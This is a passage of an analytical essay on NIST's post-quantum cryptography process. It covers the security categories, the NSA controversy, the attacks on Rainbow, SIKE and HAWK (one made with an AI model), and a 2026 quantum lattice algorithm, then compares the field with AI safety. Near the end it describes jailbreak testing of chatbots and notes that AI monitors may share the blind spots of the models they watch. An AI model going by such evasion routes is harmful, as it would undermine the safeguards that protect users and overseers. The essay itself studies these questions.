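Submitters needed a common scale for security, but Chen and colleagues noted that researchers had not agreed on an equivalent of bits of security for quantum attacks. In its August 2016 draft, NIST gave two numbers for each security level, one for classical attacks and one for quantum attacks.

Commenters objected, particularly to the second level. NIST had based this level on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which it estimated at 128 bits for an ordinary computer and 80 bits for a quantum one. Some quantum algorithms need fewer steps for this task, but they also need a very large amount of hardware. Bernstein had argued in 2009 that an attacker would do at least as well by spending the money on ordinary computers. A comment in NIST's notes from November 2015 mistakenly cites his paper as support for the 80-bit figure.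 After the objections, NIST withdrew the figure and cited the paper publicly.

In the final call, NIST defined each security category by an example. A scheme belongs to category 1 if breaking it takes at least as much computation as finding an AES-128 key, by every measure that matters in practice. If quantum computers turn out to be better or worse at attacking AES than expected, the threshold for the category changes accordingly.

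| Category | At least as hard to break as | Draft: ordinary and quantum bits | Final: ordinary attack, in gates | Final: quantum attack, in gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AES-128, by finding the key | 128 and 64 | 2^143 | 2^170 / D |
| 2 | SHA-256, by finding a matching pair | 128 and 80 | 2^146 | None given |
| 3 | AES-192, by finding the key | 192 and 96 | 2^207 | 2^233 / D |
| 4 | SHA-384, by finding a matching pair | 192 and 128 | 2^210 | None given |
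| 5 | AES-256, by finding the key | 256 and 128 | 2^272 | 2^298 / D |

D is the largest number of gates, or elementary operations, that a quantum computer can carry out one after another. The limit matters because Grover's algorithm gains little from being divided among many machines. Without this limit, a single machine can search 2^128 keys in about 2^64 steps. If each machine must stop after 2^40 steps, it can search only 2^80 keys, because the number of keys searched grows with the square of the number of steps. The attacker then needs 2^48 machines, which take 2^88 steps in total.

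Each step involves a complete AES encryption, so the number of gates is higher than the number of steps. NIST estimated that a quantum computer of the kind then envisioned might run about 2^40 gates in sequence in a year. With that limit, finding an AES-128 key takes 2^170 / 2^40 = 2^130 quantum gates, compared with 2^143 classical gates. The quantum computer still has an advantage, but a far smaller one than the draft's drop from 128 bits to 64 had suggested. If an attacker can wait long enough to run 2^64 gates in sequence, the figure falls to 2^106.

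NIST advised submitters to concentrate on the first three security categories and to offer at least one stronger version in case attacks improved. The categories were broad enough to include schemes from different families, so reviewers could compare the sizes and speeds of schemes in the same category. The categories did not make the security estimates more reliable, because each team still had to work out how much computation the best attack on its scheme required. A year earlier, two teams' estimates for the same lattice parameters had differed by 78 bits.

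### The response

By the deadline NIST had received 82 submissions. It accepted 69 as complete and proper in December 2017, and five of those teams soon withdrew, which left 64. NIST's counts by family were as follows:

| Family | Encryption and key exchange | Signatures | Total received | Left after the withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice-based | 24 | 4 | 28 | 26 |
| Code-based | 19 | 5 | 24 | 19 |
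| Multivariate | 6 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| Hash-based | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Other | 10 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Total | 59 | 23 | 82 | 64 |

NIST underestimated the work. In an internal talk in February 2016, the team expected the project to need "not (quite) as much" effort as SHA-3. The project drew 18 more complete submissions than SHA-3 had, covering several kinds of mathematics and more than one function. The same talk proposed ignoring isogeny-based schemes, but the call was open to everyone, and SIKE was the only isogeny-based submission, among the 13 listed as "other".

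Most teams could not have invented a scheme, analyzed it and written two programs for it in the eleven months the call allowed. Many adapted designs from the previous decade, a sign of how much the earlier research mattered. The first workshop, in 2006, had seventeen speakers, and NIST now received more submissions than that in the code-based family alone.

However, NIST received more than twice as many proposals for encryption and key exchange as for signatures, which makes sense given that encryption was more urgent. The largest group of signature schemes was multivariate, a family with one of the worst records of surviving attacks. The number of submissions was also a poor measure of their quality, since NIST had checked only that each package met the formal requirements. NIST would judge the schemes' security in the next stage.

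### The dispute over the NSA's role

The NSA's part in this process was sensitive because of its role in earlier NIST standards. NIST proposed the signature standard DSA in 1991 without mentioning that the NSA had designed it, which the public learned through a lawsuit. After Dual EC, outside reviewers advised NIST to document all its decisions and to say which authorities it had consulted. In the 2016 call, NIST promised to analyze the submissions in a manner "open and transparent to the public".

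Bernstein came to doubt this promise in 2020 and began requesting records under the Freedom of Information Act. In March 2022 he asked for everything NIST had on the project, including records of any meeting with the NSA that mentioned "quantum". NIST replied that this was too broad because its work on quantum physics includes atomic clocks. He sued that August, and the first records arrived in September. Bernstein (2023), in *Newer records regarding NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*, asked for later documents. NIST found that request in its junk mail folder three weeks later, and he filed a second lawsuit in October 2023.

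Bernstein (2023) claims that NIST's post-quantum team consisted mostly of NSA employees. The March 2014 presentation to the advisory board lists its author as NIST's "Post Quantum Cryptography Team", with a shared email address. *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights* names ten NSA employees who received mail at that address and an eleventh who joined later. Bernstein dates the membership list to early September 2016, a month after the draft criteria, and says it contains more people from the NSA than from NIST. A January 2016 email planning the Fukuoka announcement had already mentioned that the NSA received messages sent to the address.

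The list is good evidence that NSA employees could follow the team's discussions while the public could not. It is weaker evidence about who made the decisions, because people on a mailing list may only read it. A March 2016 draft of the call planned a selection panel "composed of NIST employees", and seven people signed the April report as authors for NIST.

The emails also show that a visitor, whom Bernstein identifies as an NSA employee, was due at NIST on 12 January 2016. NIST's team arranged to go over its plans with the NSA on 26 January, a month before presenting them in Fukuoka. *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights* lists that meeting as scheduled, but an email from the following day shows that it had not taken place and that the NSA still wanted to meet soon. The team also expected a visit on 2 February from Michael Groves of Britain's CESG, who had helped design and break Soliloquy. Ahead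 of his visit, he sent draft ETSI documents that NIST's staff were told to keep to themselves.

Moody told colleagues that he appreciated the NSA's feedback on the draft report, and that it had provided "a perspective I think we were lacking". One of the comments survives. It concerns NIST's warning that post-quantum systems needed more analysis. The NSA's reviewer thought NIST had just argued against its own warning by admitting that trust in existing systems also rested on a lack of known attacks, and asked when such a lack would be enough. The question was reasonable, but it pushed NIST towards endorsing algorithms sooner. NIST kept the warning in the published report.

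According to NIST, the NSA had little influence. In 2020 NIST acknowledged feedback from the NSA but described it as minor and editorial. Slides from that September, quoted on the cr.yp.to blog, state that "NIST alone makes the PQC standardization decisions, based on publicly available information". Matthew Scholl, who headed NIST's computer security division, said in 2021 that the agency had "shown all our work". US law requires NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, when it develops standards. The cooperation was also partly public, since NIST had listed the joint session before the advisory board in October 2015 under the title "NIST and NSA Future Plans for Quantum Resistant Cryptography".

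Scholl's statement is still hard to defend, because so many internal documents came out only through the lawsuits. Some later records also show that the NSA did more than light editing. In February 2018 the NSA sent NIST a document that praised lattice schemes as well understood. When NIST preferred Kyber to New Hope, it argued in its report that New Hope's security was "never better" than Kyber's, using an NSA employee's wording almost unchanged. Bernstein considers the argument mathematically wrong and says that NIST barely checked it.

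Bernstein suspects that the NSA has been steering NIST towards algorithms it secretly knows how to break. DES and Dual EC make this worry reasonable, and no public evidence could rule it out, because an agency with a secret attack would be unlikely to mention it in its correspondence with NIST. But none of the records he has highlighted shows such an attack. Dual EC contained two unexplained numbers supplied by the NSA, whereas the post-quantum candidates came from teams of researchers who published their designs and their reasons. Bernstein also had a stake in the outcome as a designer of several submissions, although he wrote in 2020 that these seemed well placed and were not the point.

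NIST could have avoided much of the dispute by treating the NSA like any other commenter. It posted the public's comments on the draft criteria online, but the NSA's comments on the draft report became public only years later, through Bernstein's lawsuits. During the AES contest, the NSA had published its hardware tests of the five finalists, so anyone who distrusted the agency could check the results.

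## What the earlier research delivered after 2016

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024, seven years and eight months after the call. ML-KEM is for encryption and key exchange, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. NIST (2024) encouraged system administrators to start switching to them as soon as possible. It had selected another signature scheme, FN-DSA, in July 2022, and added a second encryption scheme, HQC, in March 2025.

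### Where the selected algorithms came from

All five refine designs that researchers had published by the end of 2016. The table counts the years from the oldest root, and from the closest ancestor, to NIST's selection:

| Algorithm (name as submitted) | Oldest root | Closest ancestor before 2017 | Years to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM (Kyber) | Learning with errors, 2005 | Ring-LWE encryption, 2010 | 17 and 12 |
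| ML-DSA (Dilithium) | Lyubashevsky's lattice signatures, 2009 | A more compact version by Bai and Galbraith, 2014 | 13 and 8 |
| SLH-DSA (SPHINCS+) | Merkle's hash trees, 1979 | SPHINCS, 2015 | 43 and 7 |
| FN-DSA (Falcon) | NTRU, 1998 | Leak-free sampling on NTRU lattices, 2014 | 24 and 8 |
| HQC | Alekhnovich's code-based encryption, 2003 | First paper on the HQC design, 2016 | 22 and 9 |

ML-KEM arranges short ring-LWE polynomials in a small square table, which gives it less symmetry than New Hope and much smaller keys than Frodo.

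ML-DSA and FN-DSA use methods published before the call to avoid the leak that broke NTRUSign. In 2009 Vadim Lyubashevsky proposed that signers add a random number to the secret and discard any result that would reveal something about it. For example, if the secret is a whole number between −2 and 2, the signer adds a random whole number from −10 to 10, publishes the sum only if it lies between −8 and 8, and otherwise tries again. Each of the 17 possible sums is then equally likely whatever the secret is, so the published sums reveal nothing about it. ML-DSA does this with long lists of numbers. In FN-DSA, the signer picks a nearby lattice point at random from a bell curve whose shape doesn't depend on the secret vectors, a method that Craig Gentry, Chris Peikert and Vinod Vaikuntanathan published in 2008.

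In 2005 the organizers of the Leuven workshop listed four systems as conjecturally safe, and three of them have held up well. SLH-DSA uses Merkle's trees, FN-DSA uses NTRU's lattices, and nobody has broken McEliece's encryption. The fourth system was HFE. In 2020 Chengdong Tao, Albrecht Petzoldt and Jintai Ding found an attack on its signature versions, which ended the chances of the HFE-based candidate GeMSS.

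The FN-DSA and HQC standards are not finished. On 30 November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, whose list of NIST's structured-lattice standards did not yet include FN-DSA. NIST wanted HQC as a second encryption standard that does not rely on lattices, and expected to complete it in 2027. It preferred HQC to BIKE, a descendant of the 2013 MDPC codes, because it had more confidence in the analysis of HQC's decryption failure rate. In April 2025, however, Bernstein noted on the cr.yp.to blog that someone had reported design flaws in HQC that month and that its team had announced changes.

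NIST said in 2025 that it might standardize Classic McEliece after the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had finished its own standard, because two parallel efforts could produce incompatible versions. ISO was then considering a draft that covered Classic McEliece, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, the successor to Frodo.

Bernstein, a member of the Classic McEliece team, thinks NIST's reasons for the delay are poor. By his count, breaking the smallest version takes about 2^157 bit operations with attack ideas from the 1980s and 2^151 with today's. Attacks on lattices have improved far more. A 2010 paper estimated 2^150 operations for a lattice problem of dimension 256, and NIST's recent estimate for dimension 512 is between 2^135 and 2^158. He also calculated that once a key is used for more than about 388 messages, the smallest McEliece version transmits less data in total than the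 smallest version of ML-KEM. These figures are a good reason to offer Classic McEliece as an alternative, but they don't show that ML-KEM is insecure at its present size.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, a multivariate signature scheme that Ding and Dieter Schmidt designed in 2005, was one of the three signature finalists in NIST's process. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, which described an attack that recovered a secret key in 53 hours on average at the lowest security level of the second-round version.

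The public key in that version consists of 64 quadratic formulas in 96 unknowns. Every formula gives zero on a hidden set of inputs, and anyone who finds one of these inputs can quickly work out the rest of the key. Like the attackers of SFLASH, Beullens compared the output for a sum of two inputs with the outputs for each input alone. If the attacker fixes one input at random, this comparison yields 64 linear equations in the other. For about one random choice in 16, one of the hidden inputs satisfies these equations. The attacker uses them to eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns, which leaves 64 quadratic equations in 32 unknowns, a system that is feasible to solve. If it has no solution, the attacker makes another random choice.

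In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE, the isogeny-based scheme, in the process for another round of study. Twenty-five days later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven, the university that had hosted the first PQCrypto workshop, posted an attack that broke it. On a single processor core, the attack took about 62 minutes against the smallest version and 20 hours and 37 minutes against the largest.

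Their attack used the extra points that each SIKE user publishes and a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The attacker guesses the next part of the secret chain of isogenies and uses the published points to build a map from a pair of elliptic curves to a two-dimensional surface. If the guess is right, the surface splits into a pair of curves again, which almost never happens when the guess is wrong. The attacker can therefore test the chain piece by piece. In the smallest version of SIKE, one user's chain has 137 steps with about three choices at each, which gives roughly 3^137 possible chains, but testing each step separately takes only a few hundred guesses.

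Schwabe stresses in his 2025 review that SIKE was broken without any warning. Competent people had tried to break it for a decade, and its designers had even reduced its parameters during the standardization process after an analysis suggested that the known attacks required more computation than previously thought. The successful attack used a 25-year-old tool from a part of geometry that few cryptographers knew.

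Rainbow had gone unbroken for 17 years and the isogeny scheme for 11, longer than any of the earlier designs in the table of broken schemes. NIST's process was slow enough that both were broken before either could become a standard. If NIST had stopped after three years of scrutiny, the minimum in its plan, it would have decided in late 2020, when Rainbow was a finalist and nobody had a practical attack on it.

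### The shortage of compact signatures

Rainbow's attraction was its tiny signatures. The table gives sizes for the lowest security level each scheme offers for general use:

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | In use, vulnerable to quantum computers |
| ML-DSA | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | Standard |
| SLH-DSA, small version | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Standard |
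| FN-DSA | 897 bytes | 666 bytes | Selected, not yet a standard |
| Rainbow | 161,600 bytes | 66 bytes | Broken |
| HAWK | 1,024 bytes | 555 bytes | Withdrawn |

Opening a secure web connection typically involves about five signatures and two public keys. Together they take up 448 bytes with elliptic curves and 14,724 bytes with ML-DSA. FN-DSA would reduce this to about 5,100 bytes, but its signing procedure needs floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to program without leaking secrets through timing.

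In September 2022 NIST called for more signature schemes, mainly ones that did not rely on structured lattices, since ML-DSA and FN-DSA both do. It was also interested in short signatures that are quick to check. NIST accepted 40 candidates in 2023, and nine reached the third round in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Almost ten years after its original call, NIST was still looking for a compact signature based on different mathematics, a shortage already visible in the 2017 submissions.

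### Eight years of checking

Submitters had 11 months to prepare their packages. The scrutiny then took 55 months, within the three to five years NIST had planned, and NIST needed another 25 months to write and publish the first standards. The whole process took nearly eight years because designing, testing and drafting had to happen one after another, and already having the main ideas did not speed it up.

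The weakest submissions were rejected quickly. One scheme encrypted each bit of a message as 4,000 bytes. NIST accepted the submissions in December 2017, and on 21 December Lorenz Panny posted a few lines of code that recovered each bit without the key by comparing two averages.

Reviewers also found mistakes in the schemes that eventually won. Schwabe, who helped design Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+, gives examples from his own teams:

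- The first Dilithium program sometimes produced two equal random numbers in a row, which let an attacker recover the key. Peter Pessl reported this in December 2017, and the team changed the code the next day.
- A later version of Dilithium condensed messages to 384 bits. An attacker could find two messages with the same digest in about 2^192 steps, too few for NIST's highest category.
- The original security proof for SPHINCS+ relied on a second input with the same hash, but such an input often doesn't exist.
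- In April 2022 Sydney Antonov found an attack on the way SPHINCS+ used SHA-256. It was too expensive to matter in category 1 but broke the security claims for categories 3 and 5.

The submitted code was often poor. Schwabe and six colleagues cleaned it up and found problems in the code for almost every scheme. Three encryption and four signature programs had memory errors, and four encryption programs did not run in constant time. In 2018 Bernstein wrote that NIST's project, though important and timely, had produced "the largest regression ever in the quality of cryptographic software". Schwabe also regretted that the people who ran the main speed comparisons had entered schemes themselves.

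Most of these errors arose when researchers turned an idea into an exact specification and working software. Before 2016 only a few teams, such as the designers of New Hope and SPHINCS, had done that work, so the field's engineering was less ready than its mathematics.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine candidates left in May 2026. Its public key is a disguised description of a grid of whole-number points, and the secret key removes the disguise. On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack that one of its researchers had developed with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a symmetry of HAWK's lattice that halves the effective strength of a key. CyberScoop reported that HAWK's keys would have to double in size to compensate, which would remove much of its appeal.

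HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are meant for NIST's security levels, while HAWK-256 serves only as a target for cryptanalysts, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic recovered keys good enough to forge signatures for two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). A separate team attacked HAWK by another route using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but nobody recovered a key for HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024.

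HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack's public disclosure, according to Qtonic Quantum, a company newsletter. They had received the attack in June, so they had more than 17 hours to check it. The scheme had been public since 2022 and had survived two rounds of expert review. The attack does not affect ML-DSA or FN-DSA, which lack the symmetry that the model exploited.

### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

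Peter Shor's algorithm breaks RSA because it is fast at any practical key size. Lattice schemes depend on no comparable algorithm existing for lattices, and researchers tested that assumption twice in the second half of 2026. In August, Daniel Simon, whose earlier algorithm had inspired Shor's, posted a draft with a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. In response, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved a theorem that rules out his approach, and they know of no way around it. Simon revised the draft in October, but their theorem still holds.

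On 16 November Anthropic shared findings about lattices with several members of CIRG, and it published them on 30 November. The main result, which unreleased Claude models discovered and which has held up, is a quantum algorithm for structured lattices of the kind used in ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA. Its running time is quasi-polynomial in n, the number of coefficients in each polynomial. It grows roughly like n^(log n), much more slowly than an exponential.

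With n = 256, an attack that takes 2^n steps needs 2^256, while one that takes n^(log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, needs 256^8, or 2^64. Doubling n raises the first figure to 2^512 and the second only to 2^81. These numbers don't apply to ML-KEM, because the exponent also grows with the rank k, which is the number of polynomials in each row of its table. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Earlier attacks that ignore the structure need vastly less computation and are still impractical.

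ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k, which makes the new algorithm much slower. FN-DSA's stronger version doubles n from 512 to 1,024, and the algorithm's advantage grows with n. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, pointed out that all these values are far too small for the algorithm to be faster than older methods. He advised current users of the schemes to do nothing for now, since a hurried change could introduce mistakes.

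Specialists took longer to agree on what the result meant for the theory. Before the paper appeared, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that ring-LWE and its relatives could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He qualified this in an update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), after learning how strongly the running time depends on the rank. CIRG expects others to improve the algorithm soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will extend to the sizes in use.

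The algorithm bears on the old dispute between Bernstein and Peikert about structure in lattices. In June 2026 Bernstein had argued on the cr.yp.to blog that no expert would still rely on ideal lattices, although the proofs for ring-LWE assume that problems on those lattices are hard. The November algorithm exploits cyclotomic number systems, which he had distrusted since Soliloquy. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them, so FrodoKEM, which uses them, now looks more attractive. But Peikert's view that structure matters only if it helps an attacker also still holds, because at practical sizes this attack performs worse than attacks that ignore the structure.

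NIST (2026) stated on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. CIRG recommended continuing the move to them, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. It also advised users to choose the highest security level practical for them, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly. It urged NIST to standardize more kinds of public-key encryption and signatures, even if they are less efficient.

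### Deadlines and installed systems

ML-KEM is much more widely used than the signature standards. Schwabe reports that by April 2025 it protected more than 100 billion connections a day at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. According to Ryan, most web browsers and servers support it, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage and the remote-login program OpenSSH. A few companies control much of this software and can update it automatically. Google had shown in 2016 that such a change works.

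Even on the web, post-quantum encryption may protect only part of the route between a visitor and a website. The visitor's browser connects to Cloudflare, which often has to fetch the page from the website's own server over a second connection. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that the first connection can use a post-quantum key exchange while the second does not.

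Signatures require changes by many more organizations, including certificate issuers and the makers of chips that check software when a device starts. Signatures were also less urgent, and Ryan found that few protocols use ML-DSA yet. NIST's October 2026 guidance, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues), covers protocols, software libraries, hardware, certificates and applications. An organization may have to wait for suppliers of all of these.

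The main deadlines in December 2026 were as follows:

| Deadline | Set by | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | NSA | New equipment for national security systems |
| 2027 | Cloudflare | All of its own systems |
| 2029 | Google | Its own systems |
| End of 2030 | White House | Key exchange in the most sensitive civilian federal systems |
| End of 2031 | White House | Signatures in the same systems |
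| End of 2035 | NIST | All remaining uses of RSA and elliptic curves under its standards |

Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* describes the White House's deadlines, and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives NIST's. Cloudflare (2026) had aimed for 2029, but on 3 December it brought that target forward by two years because AI was speeding up research.

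NIST estimates that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). A transition of that length that began with the August 2024 standards would end between 2034 and 2044. Agencies with the most sensitive systems have until the end of 2030 to transition key exchange, a little over six years after the standards and four years after December 2026.

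On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies disclosed that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for faster adoption (Kovacs 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The NSA also warned buyers that they may never be able to secure some of the equipment on sale today (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

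## What the case suggests for AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident or misuse. Its central technical problem, alignment, is to build systems that do what people intend and stay under human control, even if the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them.

### Published comparisons

Few people have compared AI safety with post-quantum cryptography in print. Eighteen months before the NSA's statement, Muehlhauser (2014) came close in *Ronald de Wolf on Quantum Computing*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organization. He asked de Wolf, a quantum-computing theorist, how people in that field choose what to work on when the machine doesn't exist yet, and explained that MIRI's own research was even more speculative. He also asked whether the world should move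 to post-quantum cryptography within about 20 years. De Wolf called that "a wise precaution" for sensitive data and thought it made sense to start at once. Neither of them asked what AI researchers could learn from the cryptographers.

Muehlhauser (2017), in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the obvious ways to grow a young field, such as workshops, conferences, fellowships and research centres, often work. The growth of PQCrypto fits this finding, but his eight cases, which range from bioethics to animal advocacy, don't include cryptography.

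In AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa rated about 20 historical efforts to address a threat long in advance. An effort scored high if people acted decades ahead, against a novel and severe threat, with little feedback on whether they were on the right track. He gave Open Quantum Safe, an open-source project for quantum-resistant cryptography, 6.80 out of 10, above the average of 5.6. He also spent 45 minutes researching the 2006 PQCrypto workshop but could not find enough information to rate it.

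Other works draw narrower parallels. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* compares working methods, such as hiring people to attack one's own system. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes AI safety benchmarks modeled on NIST's encryption standards. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) likens cryptographers who now face AI mathematicians to those who faced Shor's algorithm in 1994. None of these works examines whether the conditions that helped the cryptographers also hold for AI safety. The comparison below is therefore an inference from the two histories, not a summary of an established debate.

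### The argument for starting early

A small field can start work before anyone knows when the threat will arrive, as the seventeen speakers at Leuven did in 2006. Over the next ten years, the field built up designs, attacks on those designs, and people who knew both. When an institution decides to act, it can draw on that work and expertise, as NIST did with its call.

If researchers had not spent the previous decade on post-quantum cryptography, more money in 2016 could not have made up for it. Someone new to lattices would have needed years to learn how NTRUSign leaked its key and why the repairs failed. The leaders of the EU's main post-quantum project already had about ten years' experience when it started.

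One success is weak evidence for a general rule. Muehlhauser also looked at failure modes in cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, two small fields whose founders started long before the technology they hoped for. The cryptographers were also lucky that homomorphic encryption drew theorists to lattices.

AI safety already has more people than post-quantum cryptography had in 2016. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and related subjects. In 2022 the same author counted 300 and 100, respectively. The figures are educated guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One commenter noted that each revision had raised the estimates for past years, and thought the current count might be too low by 50 to 100%.

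The technical AI safety field grew by about 21% a year, which doubles it in a little over three and a half years. Another commenter estimated that the number of researchers who make AI more capable grows by 30 to 40% a year. At 35%, that number doubles every two years and four months, so AI safety would be falling behind despite growing quickly.

### Eighteen years against the forecasts

Post-quantum cryptography took ten and a half years to get from its first workshop to NIST's call, and more than eighteen to get to its first standards. The comparable starting date for AI safety is debatable. MIRI dates from 2000, but a commenter on the headcount who knew the field in 2015 recalled at most 30 people working on existential risks from AI. If we count from 2015, AI safety is now about as old as post-quantum cryptography was at NIST's call, and at the same pace its first standards would arrive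 in 2033.

AI safety standards finished around 2033 could come too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, says there is "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans by about 2035. That would leave only about two years to put the standards into use.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. NIST took 25 months to write and publish its first post-quantum standards after choosing the algorithms. At that pace, an agency that began writing standards in December 2026 would publish them in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date. That date is a goal rather than a forecast, and an automated researcher need not be dangerous in itself. But progress could become much faster once AI does most AI research. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, thinks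 this "intelligence explosion" might take 3 to 12 months by default.

Todd would prefer to spread it over ten years, and argues that even one extra year at the right moment could reduce the risks significantly. Cryptographers had no comparable option. Mosca's inequality requires them to guess how many years remain until a large quantum computer exists, and nobody proposed slowing the physicists down. Governments and companies could at least try to slow AI development, though Todd considers a significant slowdown unlikely for now.

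Even with enough time, AI safety can follow the cryptographers' path only if its problem resembles theirs. Five conditions helped the cryptographers, and AI safety meets some of these much better than others.

### A threat defined in advance

Cryptographers knew from Shor's paper which problems a quantum computer would make easy, and they knew that the details of the hardware would hardly matter. De Wolf explained to Muehlhauser that theorists work with an abstract model of quantum bits and elementary operations, and that any large quantum computer can imitate any other with moderate extra work. For example, if a machine allows only neighbouring bits to interact, a program can first swap distant bits until they are adjacent. He thought this made quantum computing unusual, because its power was easier to predict for the long term than for the next few years. A designer in 2006 could therefore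 rule out systems based on factoring without knowing who would build the machine, when, or from what.

AI safety has no such model. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini explained the difficulty to alignment researchers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Suppose a chatbot must never give instructions for building a bomb. To test this automatically, researchers need a formula that equals 1 whenever an answer contains such instructions and 0 otherwise, and Carlini did not know how to write one. Researchers often check instead whether they can make the chatbot begin its answer with a phrase like "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". Even if they can't, an attacker might get the instructions by asking another way.

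The threat is harder still to define for an AI system that pursues its own goals, because nobody knows in advance what it would do. Researchers can measure narrower failures, such as how often a model flatters its users, but a list of known failures does not describe the threat. Cryptographers had a milder version of this problem. They knew from Shor's algorithm how RSA could be attacked, but not how its replacements might be, as the lattice algorithm of November 2026 showed.

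### Candidates that researchers can attack early

Cryptanalysts broke SFLASH and NTRUSign on ordinary PCs, long before anyone had a useful quantum computer. AI researchers are in some ways better off than cryptographers were in 2006, because they can experiment on real AI systems, while nobody then could run Shor's algorithm on a real key. AI researchers' methods can fail in public, where others can learn from the failures.

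AI Impacts found that such feedback is common. None of the efforts it rated scored above 7 out of 10 for lack of feedback, and even people who seemed to have only one chance had usually learned something from similar events. Planners for Hurricane Katrina, for instance, could study earlier hurricanes. Korzekwa suggested that AI researchers may also get more feedback than they expect, or that AI may be a rare exception in which there is no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

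Even plentiful feedback doesn't guarantee progress. Carlini comes from a field that studies how tiny changes to a picture mislead image classifiers. In his example, a classifier recognizes a tabby cat, but after changes a person can hardly see, it labels the picture as guacamole with 99% confidence. Finding such changes is almost automatic. A program trains a classifier by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors, and an attacker uses the same procedure to adjust the picture so that the errors increase.

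Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers in ten years but made very limited progress, although with such a convenient test they should have found good defences quickly. Carlini demonstrated this on a defence from a leading security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on normal pictures, and its accuracy rose when he ran the designers' own attack. He then changed one character in their code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%. The best defences improved steadily until 2020 and hardly at all after that.

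Carlini expected language models to be harder to defend than image classifiers, mainly because the defences are harder to test. He could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model. He conceded that text might be easier to protect than pictures, because an attacker has fewer possible inputs to choose from.

A failed attack is also weaker evidence in AI safety than in cryptography. McEliece's 1978 design has not changed, so each new failure to break it adds to the evidence that it is secure. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a method that controls one model may not control a more capable successor. AI safety researchers therefore have plenty to attack, but the evidence from failed attacks goes out of date much faster.

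### A replacement that does the same job

Google could try New Hope in Chrome by changing little more than the key exchange. NIST could ask for algorithms in 2016 because it was already clear what a replacement had to do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and funds research, runs the Alignment Project, described as the largest open call for alignment research so far. The institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two questions for applicants. How can people prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even if the systems try? And how can people design systems that don't try in the first place? These questions are much more open than a request for a key exchange that fits into existing web software.

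The funded projects are also varied. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one by LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Two Stanford researchers are working on a training method whose results would be easier to predict, and a group of economists is studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. LawZero's design might be safer than today's AI agents, but a company that sells agents to carry out tasks could not simply replace them with it.

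The closest thing to a replaceable part in an AI system is a safeguard outside the model, such as a second program that monitors the model and blocks dangerous actions. A company can add one without redesigning its model, much as Google added New Hope to an existing key exchange. In Google's trial, however, an attacker had to break two systems based on different mathematics. A monitor built from a similar AI model may fail to detect the same problems as the model it monitors.

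### A trusted body that can issue a call

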